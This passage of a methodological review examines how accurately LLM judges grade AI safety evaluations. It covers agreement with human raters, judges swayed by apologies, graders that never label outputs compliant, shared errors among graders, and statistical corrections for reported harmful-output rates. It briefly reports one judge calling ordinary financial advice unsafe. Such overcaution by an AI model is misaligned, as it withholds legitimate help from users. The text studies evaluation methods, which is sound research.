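Comparing GPT-4's 0.61 with the median rater's 0.51 slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because GPT-4 could use five levels and the raters only two. When Movva and colleagues reduced its ratings to safe or unsafe, r was 0.59, still higher than for about 81% of the individual raters. Without the analysis step, the safe/unsafe correlation fell to 0.47, below the median rater's. GPT-4o, a newer model, reached only 0.51 with the better prompt.

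However, a typical rater is a low standard. The average of three randomly chosen raters correlated with the full group at 0.72. Noise in the human ratings can't explain GPT-4's shortfall. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95, which implies that a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with the average of all 112 raters.

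GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most human raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an apparently innocuous reply, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. GPT-4 was stricter than most raters on 21 other conversations. In 15 of these, the chatbot had either made a biased remark that the raters didn't find harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful one. GPT-4 seems to have applied a different standard from the raters, and it isn't obvious that the raters' standard was better.

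An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on which people rate the outputs. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared labels from more than 100 crowd raters with those of trust and safety experts, also on 350 chatbot conversations, and found that the two groups' disagreements followed patterns that depended on the content and structure of the dialogue. A judge that matches the crowd closely may therefore match the experts less well.

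### Newer results

Studies from 2026 report moderate to high agreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs in English and South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The average kappa between GPT-4o's labels and theirs was 0.64, or 0.67 with partial credit for near misses. *IndicSafe* takes the higher figure as a sign that many disagreements are borderline cases, but a rise of 0.03 is weak support because most of the disagreement remained.

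*MME-Safety* (2026), a test for models that accept images as well as text, reports 92% agreement and an average kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and people. Each of the 35 annotators labelled only 20 samples. Kappa was just 0.63 on the relevance label, despite high raw agreement, because nearly all the answers were relevant.

Human labels don't always provide an independent check on LLM judges. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one annotator sorted 2,123 conversations with companion chatbots into eight unsafe categories and a safe one. Labels from six Llama and Qwen models had a kappa of 0.59 with the annotator's. The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions, and the revised labels became the benchmark's correct answers, so a high score against them may partly reflect agreement with those models. The 0.59 is more trustworthy than scores against the revised labels because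 it was measured before the revision.

These results are new, but the grader, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Bin Safi's study includes a much newer grader, Claude Opus 5, and a small comparison with people, described below.

### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse agreement. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models in five ways. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four graders trained for safety work: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

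The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,442 in one passage, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless outputs. People labelled 1,437 outputs harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%).

The researchers measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. The four graders averaged 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the model being tested. When the models received the requests in plain form, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

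A different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers phrased the requests. The researchers also found no clear correlation between the graders' scores, individually or averaged, and the human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation. The paid labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments, they agreed with the labellers' choice of harmful or harmless in 95% of cases.

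How the researchers selected the outputs matters more. People labelled only outputs that another grader, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, because most outputs are plain refusals that people would have spent nearly all their time confirming. But it removed the easy cases, a severe form of range restriction. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are plain refusals, which a grader always labels correctly, and it labels about 55% of the other 100 correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 95.5%, so it could do very well in an ordinary validation study and barely beat guessing in this one.

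The selection may also have made the graders look worse than they would on ambiguous outputs in general. By the human labels, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the outputs it flagged, so the test consisted largely of its mistakes, which graders trained on similar material could easily repeat. The test also contained no harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how often graders overlook them.

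The human labels measured whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it couldn't run. A grader that applies a definition of harm that requires usable output could disagree with these labels and still be correct under that definition.

All four graders were also fairly old open models rather than current frontier models. The results are good evidence that these graders are unreliable on outputs that another grader has flagged, but they don't support the paper's broader claim that LLM judges in general do little better than a coin flip in such tests.

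The researchers suggest collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of treating the first one as proof that the model has failed. They also propose ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate. The graders averaged 70% accuracy on these, which is probably too optimistic because the researchers used the same results to choose the requests. Dropping the other 59 would leave developers with less information about the harms that are hardest to recognise.

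### Apologies and other surface cues

An LLM judge could agree with people quite often just by treating apologetic answers as safe, because most refusals begin with an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 LLM judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

The judges first compared 2,303 pairs of answers to harmful or sensitive prompts and decided which was safer, or declared a tie. They agreed with trained annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, the category in which most judges did best. No judge agreed with the annotators on more than 59% of the self-harm pairs.

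Different instructions probably account for some of the disagreement. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told the judges to declare a tie if both answers were equally safe, but encouraged the annotators to choose the better-written answer in that case. Even a perfect judge of safety would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on some pairs.

The next test needed no human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy that had one superficial change, so the correct verdict is a tie. In one example, a model had written tweets, as asked, claiming that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. The altered copy put an apology and a statement that the model could not respond before the same tweets.

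GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. Its net preference, the share of verdicts for the altered copy minus the share against, was 97 percentage points in the results table and 98 in the text. The table below compares it with four other judges. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judge compared two models' answers after one model's had been changed only by adding an apology.

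| Judge | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate after adding apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | -2 | 1 |
| Command R | 62% | -49 | -8 |

Apologies had a much smaller effect when the two answers really differed. A change of 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two models, and a model that apologises before complying would gain an undeserved advantage.

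A judge's agreement with people was a poor predictor of whether it would favour answers containing an apology. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but strongly preferred apologies, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement and had almost no preference. (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.) If nearly all the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, agreement on that set can't show whether a judge recognises safety or only apologies.

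Other changes had less effect. Longer wording with the same meaning hardly altered the win rates, and a false citation usually made an answer look slightly less safe. The order of the answers mattered more, changing Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend testing judges for such effects as well as for agreement with people. They also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an output contains misinformation, and having the judge reason before it gives a verdict. They did not test either suggestion.

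### Violence and advice

Graders seem to agree more about openly violent requests than about advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered six yes/no questions about whether each output refused the request, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, included warnings and was culturally sensitive. Of the 356 outputs, all written by GPT-4o-mini, 300 responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other 56 responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

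The table gives the results for the English outputs. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance.

| Question | Advice: alpha / raw agreement | Violence: alpha / raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 / 99.8% | 0.90 / 95.5% |
| Is it safe? | -0.04 / 73.8% | 0.60 / 92.0% |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 / 90.1% | 0.78 / 90.2% |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 / 82.2% | 0.52 / 80.6% |

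The judges agreed 74% of the time on the safety of advice, but alpha was slightly below zero, which means they had almost no shared view of which advice was unsafe. If 74% is the average over pairs of judges, the two figures imply that about 85% of all the labels were the same, presumably "safe", and that chance alone would produce about 75% agreement.

Much of the disagreement came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, gave all of them the same safety label in all six languages tested. Some answers predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence with no disclaimer, and whether that is unsafe depends on a policy that the judges' prompt didn't specify.

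The judges weren't always consistent with themselves either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English answer safe but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too.

This study collected no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, and all the outputs came from one model. But Movva and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and people often disagreed about advice, which suggests the problem isn't limited to these six judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement, and choosing judges separately for each criterion and kind of harm, so a grader that people have validated on violent requests still needs a separate test on financial advice.

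### Graders that almost never say "comply"

A grader can even have high agreement while never using the most important label. Bin Safi gave eight graders the same outputs and the same prompt, which asked for one of four labels: refuse, evasive, comply or gibberish. The table shows how the graders labelled 900 outputs from Gemma-3-12B. It omits the few outputs labelled gibberish. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference grader but doesn't treat its labels as the truth.

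| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Agreement with the reference grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 644 | 121 | 128 | (reference) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 84.4% |

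Llama-3.1-8B labelled no outputs as compliant, so a developer using it would have reported that the model never complied. Claude Opus 5 put the rate at 19.9%. Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of outputs because most of them were refusals. A grader that always answered "refuse" would have agreed on 71.6%. Kappa was 0.45, which is a clearer warning than the raw agreement, but you can't tell from it that Llama-3.1-8B never used the "compliant" label.

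The three smallest graders mostly labelled compliant outputs evasive. The prompt describes evasive answers as drifting into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail. Bin Safi suggests that the small graders reacted to an answer's form and overlooked its content, although the prompt told them to judge the content. gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliant outputs than the much larger model in its family, so size doesn't fully explain the errors. The graders that avoided the problem were larger or reasoned before answering, but Bin Safi did not test whether reasoning would have helped the small ones. An additional grader tuned for safety, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also avoided the problem and labelled 159 of the outputs compliant. The study did not test dedicated safety classifiers or prompts with only two labels.

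Four volunteers labelled 188 outputs sampled from this set and from another set of 900 outputs. Their labels, weighted to represent the full sets, gave the following estimates of the share of compliant outputs.

| Labels from | Gemma-3-12B's outputs | Qwen2.5-7B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.7% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9% | 16.5% |
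| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is encouraging for the newest grader, but the human estimate for Gemma's outputs is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.8% to 40.8%. Claude Opus 5 and the volunteers could also reach similar totals while picking different outputs. On outputs that the reference grader had called evasive, Claude Opus 5 matched the human label only 50% of the time in one set and 56% in the other. Pairs of volunteers agreed much better on the outputs that both had labelled, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.80, although those samples included easier cases.

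The volunteers and the graders also used slightly different definitions of compliance. The volunteers were told to count an answer as compliant if it gave the user what they had asked for, even if the information was common knowledge. The graders' prompt required the information to be actionable and specific. This difference may explain why the volunteers found more compliance than any grader did.

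Bin Safi mainly recommends publishing how often each grader used each label. A row with 180 evasive labels and no compliant ones is an obvious reason to read some of the evasive outputs. Bin Safi also proposes an automatic warning for when several graders have scored the same outputs. It leaves out graders that do no better than always giving the reference grader's most common label. It then flags any grader that uses a label at most a third as often as the second most frequent user of that label. In the table, the second-highest count for "comply" is 164, so the threshold is about 55, and the rule flags the three smallest graders.

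The check is free and needs no human labels, but it can't detect a grader that uses each label about as often as the other graders do but applies it to the wrong outputs. It also applies only when at least one grader gives the label to 10% or more of outputs. On outputs from a model that refused more often, every grader labelled fewer than 10% compliant, so the check didn't flag Llama-3.1-8B, although it agreed with the reference grader on only two of the 41 outputs that the reference grader had labelled compliant.

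### Why agreement among graders doesn't prove them right

Developers often use a panel of graders and take the majority vote. This works well when the graders' errors are independent: if three graders are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the majority is right only 80% of the time if all three make the same mistakes, and their unanimous verdicts then seem more certain than they are.

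Safety graders seem to share mistakes. In Bin Safi's data, the reference grader labelled 128 of Gemma's outputs compliant. Llama-3.1-8B agreed on none, Gemma-2-9B on five and Qwen3-8B on 42. A majority vote of these three could have labelled at most five of the 128 compliant, because Llama-3.1-8B agreed on none and so both other graders had to agree.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested agreement directly with a concordance score. If p is the share of graders that call an output harmful, then:

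concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 - p) log₂ (1 - p)

The concordance score for four graders is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged this score for each request and compared it with the graders' accuracy. High concordance did not reliably mean high accuracy, and on several requests the graders were almost unanimous but consistently wrong.

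The researchers also found that when only one of the other three graders was right about an output, the remaining grader was right 34% to 45% of the time, which is below chance. If the graders' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level. Shared training data, similar definitions of harm and the same sensitivity to wording could produce correlated errors, though the study doesn't separate these causes.

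Carefully chosen panels can still help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, which was hard to mislead, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, one of which tended to favour the first answer and the other the second. This panel was less sensitive to surface cues than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Its agreement with people was 70%, compared with 71% for the best single judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the panel's members using results from the same tests, so it may do less well on new data.

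A majority vote can also discard the most useful judgement. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the majority would usually have overruled Claude Haiku 4.5 on financial advice. If the developer's policy forbids unqualified credit-score predictions, Haiku was right, and the other judges' agreement made the wrong verdict seem more reliable.

Disagreement among graders is still an easy way to find outputs that people should read. Developers should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because errors that all the graders share produce no disagreement.

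## How grader errors change a reported safety result and how to correct it

A safety test usually reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests to which a model gave a harmful answer. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the attack success rate as the most widely used safety metric. It is the share of attempts to get round a model's safeguards that succeed, though researchers disagree on what counts as success. The accuracy of such a rate depends on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and on the base rate of harmful outputs, so the grader's correlation with human labels is a poor guide to it.

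### A true rate of 2% reported as 6.7%

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A developer runs it on 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. The grader flags 180 of these and 490 of the 9,800 harmless outputs. The developer therefore reports that 6.7% of outputs are harmful, more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the flags (180 of 670) are correct.

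A model that never gave a harmful answer would still get a reported rate of 5%. If the developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would only fall from 6.7% to about 5.9%, making the safety improvement look much smaller than it was.

Testing more outputs doesn't solve this. The usual 95% confidence interval for 670 flags in 10,000 outputs runs from 6.2% to 7.2%, which is narrow but far from the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this grader, the two errors cancel out at a true rate of 33%. If 60% of the outputs were harmful, the grader would flag only 56% of all outputs.

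Like kappa, the correlation with the true labels depends on the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags (here 0.90), and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged (0.95). If t is the true rate, p is the reported rate and J is sensitivity + specificity - 1, then:

r = J × √[t(1 - t)] / √[p(1 - p)]

r is 0.85 on a test set where half the outputs are harmful but 0.48 on the developer's 10,000 outputs, even though the grader's two error rates are the same in both cases. A developer who validated the grader on the balanced set could therefore quote 0.85 in good faith and still publish a badly wrong rate of harmful outputs.

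Reporting Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b as well would add nothing, because both always equal Pearson's r for yes/no labels. Rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, and ranking gives each of the 9,330 unflagged outputs the shared rank of 4,665.5 and each of the 670 flagged outputs 9,665.5. The labels still have only two values, and r doesn't depend on what those values are as long as they keep their order.

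False positives do more damage when an attack makes many attempts, because each output gives the grader another chance to be wrong. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, varies a request at random, tries it up to 10,000 times, and counts as successful if a grader flags any of the outputs. If a grader has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless outputs, which would make a failed attack look successful.

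### Two models in the wrong order

A grader with the same error rates on two models will rank them correctly on average, but it will shrink the gap between them. If the error rates differ, the ranking can change, as in this invented comparison.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful outputs | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | 5% | 10% |
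| Reported rate | 8.4% | 11.6% |

Model B is twice as safe as model A but looks worse. The grader might flag more of model B's harmless outputs because model B mentions the dangerous subject when explaining why a request is dangerous, while model A refuses in one sentence.

### The correction formula

The reported rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones, so a developer who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

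true rate = (reported rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

For the first example, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. With the grader's error rates for each model, it also gives the correct 4% for model A and 2% for model B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses an equivalent form that subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported rate and divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates.

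The formula works only if the grader does better than guessing, meaning that J (known as Youden's J) is above zero. The human labels must also be right, and the grader must have the same error rates on the test outputs as on the labelled outputs. If the false-positive rate is really 6% but a developer assumes 5%, the corrected rate will be about 3% instead of 2%.

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. If n is the number of graded outputs, and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs, the variance of the corrected rate t is approximately:

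[p(1 - p)/n + (1 - t)² × specificity × (1 - specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 - sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

With 200 labelled harmful outputs and 200 labelled harmless ones, the corrected rate in the first example is 2% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because 98% of the outputs are harmless. Labelling 2,000 harmless outputs instead of 200 would cut the margin to about 1.2 points, while labelling more harmful ones would barely change it. The corrected rate can also be negative. A reported rate of 4% would give -1.2%, from which the developer could conclude only that the true rate is probably low.

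Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 graded outputs, 200 human labels, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The usual 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested, and the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

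*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, and applied the formula to the results for 65,704 pairs. The correction relied on error rates estimated from only 164 human-labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 97%. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the papers and the error rates 10,000 times. They acknowledge that the method assumes constant error rates across all the pairs.

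### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines many grader labels with a small sample that people have labelled too. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. Instead, it measures how far the grader's rate is from the human rate on the small sample, and subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the large one:

estimated rate = grader's rate on the large sample - (grader's rate on the small sample - human rate on the small sample)

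Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen outputs and find ten harmful (2.0%), while the grader flags 34 of the same 500 (6.8%). If the grader flags 6.7% of 10,000 other outputs, the corrected estimate of their harmful rate is 6.7 - (6.8 - 2.0) = 1.9%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader's labels get:

estimated rate = human rate on the small sample + w × (grader's rate on the large sample - grader's rate on the small sample)

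Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 ignores the grader. PPI++ chooses w to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. The table shows approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for the invented grader with 500 random human labels and 10,000 other graded outputs. They are calculated with variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

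| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 | ±4.4 |
| Correction formula | ±2.3 | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 | ±2.6 |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 | ±2.4 |

At a true rate of 50%, the grader is very useful, and PPI++ gets as much precision from 500 human labels as people alone would get from about 1,600. At 2%, the correction formula and the original method are both worse than ignoring the grader, and PPI++ is only slightly better. The correlation explains the difference. With the best choice of w, and m human labels, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human labels alone by:

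1 - r² × n / (n + m)

Here the correlation r is 0.85 at the 50% rate and 0.48 at the 2% rate. A correlation measured on the actual test outputs can therefore show how many human labels a grader will save, but not whether the raw rate is right.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the correction formula. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their result implies that the formula gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited graded outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, the formula never gives a better estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the formula to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task. Many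 safety tests have low rates of harm, so a developer with a few hundred human labels may do best to report the rate from those labels directly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 human votes for each pair. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The correction formula's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. In several cases, intervals based on the raw judge labels never contained the true rate.

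This is good evidence for choosing PPI++ over the other corrections, but not for using these judges in the first place. The labelled samples contained only about 41 to 49 votes, and by ordinary sampling theory that many votes alone give an interval of roughly 25 points. The judges' Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores could add little information.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models when only 5% of the answers had known labels. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.77 with the true ranking. The method's intervals contained the true value 89% of the time. The paper calls such correlations high, but the 95% interval for rho ran from 0.45 to 0.89.

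Prediction-powered inference also depends on how developers choose the labelled outputs. Suppose a developer takes them from a public benchmark in which half the outputs are harmful. The invented grader would flag 47.5% of these, 2.5 points too low, so the method would raise the reported rate from 6.7% to 9.2%, although the true rate is 2%. The correction formula would still give 2% if the grader's error rates were the same on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes researchers pick the items to label without looking at earlier labels. A developer who keeps sending the most suspicious outputs to human labellers needs a version of the method designed for that kind of selection.

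### Error rates borrowed from another model

Human labels are expensive, so developers may want to measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for others. Doing this with models A and B makes the comparison worse. Correcting model B's reported 11.6% with model A's error rates gives 7.8%, and the false gap between the models grows from 3.2 to 3.8 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same effect with real judges. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key, so each model's true accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives the estimated gap, where positive numbers favour Gemma.

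| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | -12.7 | -11.5 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | -33.0 | -21.8 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | -0.2 | -6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels and the shared correction both favoured the wrong model, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval for Mistral Large ran from -64 to +53 points. PPI++ favoured the right model but estimated the gap at about three times its true size.

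In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges were more consistent. Even though the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind Qwen, while PPI++ put it within one point. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models as warning signs, not as proof that a comparison is safe. These results cover only two subjects, two models and questions with an answer key. Safety labels are less clear-cut, so there is little reason to expect judges' error rates on them to be more stable.

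### Similar totals, unknown agreement

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used GPT-4o to grade answers to harmful requests in ten languages. People labelled 300 of the outputs to check GPT-4o's grades. They labelled 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. The researchers describe this 4.6% discrepancy as high agreement.

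The totals are compatible with almost any level of agreement. The table shows three ways in which the 300 outputs could have produced them.

| | Best case | Coin toss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 136 | 68 | 0 |
| Only GPT-4o says unsafe | 14 | 82 | 150 |
| Only people say unsafe | 0 | 68 | 136 |
| Both safe | 150 | 82 | 14 |
| Agreement | 95.3% | 50.0% | 4.7% |

The worst case is very unlikely, but the middle column is a useful warning, because labelling each output by coin toss would also be expected to give 150 unsafe labels. GPT-4o is surely better than that, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not give the four counts needed to work out how much better. Their comparison of GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3,150 outputs has the same weakness, since it also compares how many outputs each grader put in each category.

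The sample also seems to have a different share of unsafe outputs from the main test. GPT-4o labelled 8.3%, 13.9% and 21.6% of the three trained models' outputs unsafe in that test, so a random sample of 100 outputs from each would contain about 44 unsafe ones, not 150. The researchers may have chosen a more balanced sample, or counted as unsafe some outputs that GPT-4o had labelled "invalid" in the main test.

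The uncertainty matters more for the study's small differences than for its large ones. Training on another model's refusals raised Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate from 5.0% to 21.6%, and only a large change in the grader's error rates could explain that. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which the researchers found was not statistically significant. A small change in the model's style could easily produce a difference of that size.

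### Validating a grader

A developer should first define the label and give people and the grader the same definition. The definition should cover awkward cases such as vague instructions, code that doesn't work and harmful information that is common knowledge. Some outputs will remain disputed. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, puts these in a separate category and leaves them out of its unsafe-response rate. When a grader can also answer "disputed", the benchmark calculates the grader's error rates twice, counting those answers first as safe and then as unsafe. Developers could also calculate the unsafe-response rate both ways. If 20 outputs out of 100 are unsafe, 70 safe and 10 disputed, the rate is 22% without the disputed outputs and between 20% and 30% with them, depending on how many are counted as unsafe.

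The outputs that people label should come from the test itself and include every model and type of attack. A grader's error rates on a public benchmark may not apply to longer answers, other languages, other types of request or a model with an unusual way of refusing. For example, the false-positive rate in *Who Judges the Judges?* covers safe answers to risky questions, so it can't show how often a grader would flag answers to ordinary questions.

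People need to label both flagged and unflagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision, which corrects for false flags but doesn't account for harmful outputs that the grader missed. Finding those takes a lot of labelling when harm is rare. In the first example, only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged outputs are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one on average and would have a one-in-three chance of containing none.

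Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs is a sensible way to find more of the harmful ones, but the developer must then weight the results. If people labelled 300 of each, they would find about 81 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and perhaps one among the unflagged ones. Without weights, the grader's sensitivity would appear to be about 99% and its false-positive rate 42%, when the true figures are 90% and 5%. The developer should weight each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 670/300 for a flagged output and 9,330/300 for an unflagged one.

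At least two people should label part of the sample independently, without seeing the grader's verdict, because human mistakes also distort the result. If people find every harmful output but mislabel 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, a true rate of 2% will appear to be almost 3%, and no correction based on their labels will remove that error.

The developer can then report the four counts behind the grader's error rates, and give sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and kind of harm. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness, such as the unreliable grading of financial advice that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. If a category has few labels, its error rates will be imprecise, and a wide confidence interval is more useful than a single percentage.

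The corrected rate should appear beside the raw one, with the correction method, the number of human labels and an interval that allows for errors in both samples. Fiedler recommends stating whether each model has its own labelled sample and reporting Youden's J with an interval. If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable answer. When two models answered the same prompts, the analysis should pair their answers by prompt.

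A grader needs to be checked again after any change to it, including a new prompt or model version. The human labels remain valid, so the developer only has to run the new grader on the same outputs. Fiedler cites guidance from LangChain, which makes software for building LLM applications, and a January 2026 post on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry blog, both of which recommend rerunning a judge on the same human-labelled set when the judge changes. A change to the tested model takes more work. The old labels apply to the old model's outputs, so people have to label some new ones before the developer can know whether the grader's error rates still hold.

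### Combining several metrics

Some errors might be easier to catch with several metrics than with one. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, argue for a weighted set of metrics, with human review when the evaluators disagree on something critical. Their example is an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One LLM plays the anaesthetist and writes a list of risks, other LLMs play specialists and write their own, and an LLM judge compares the lists.

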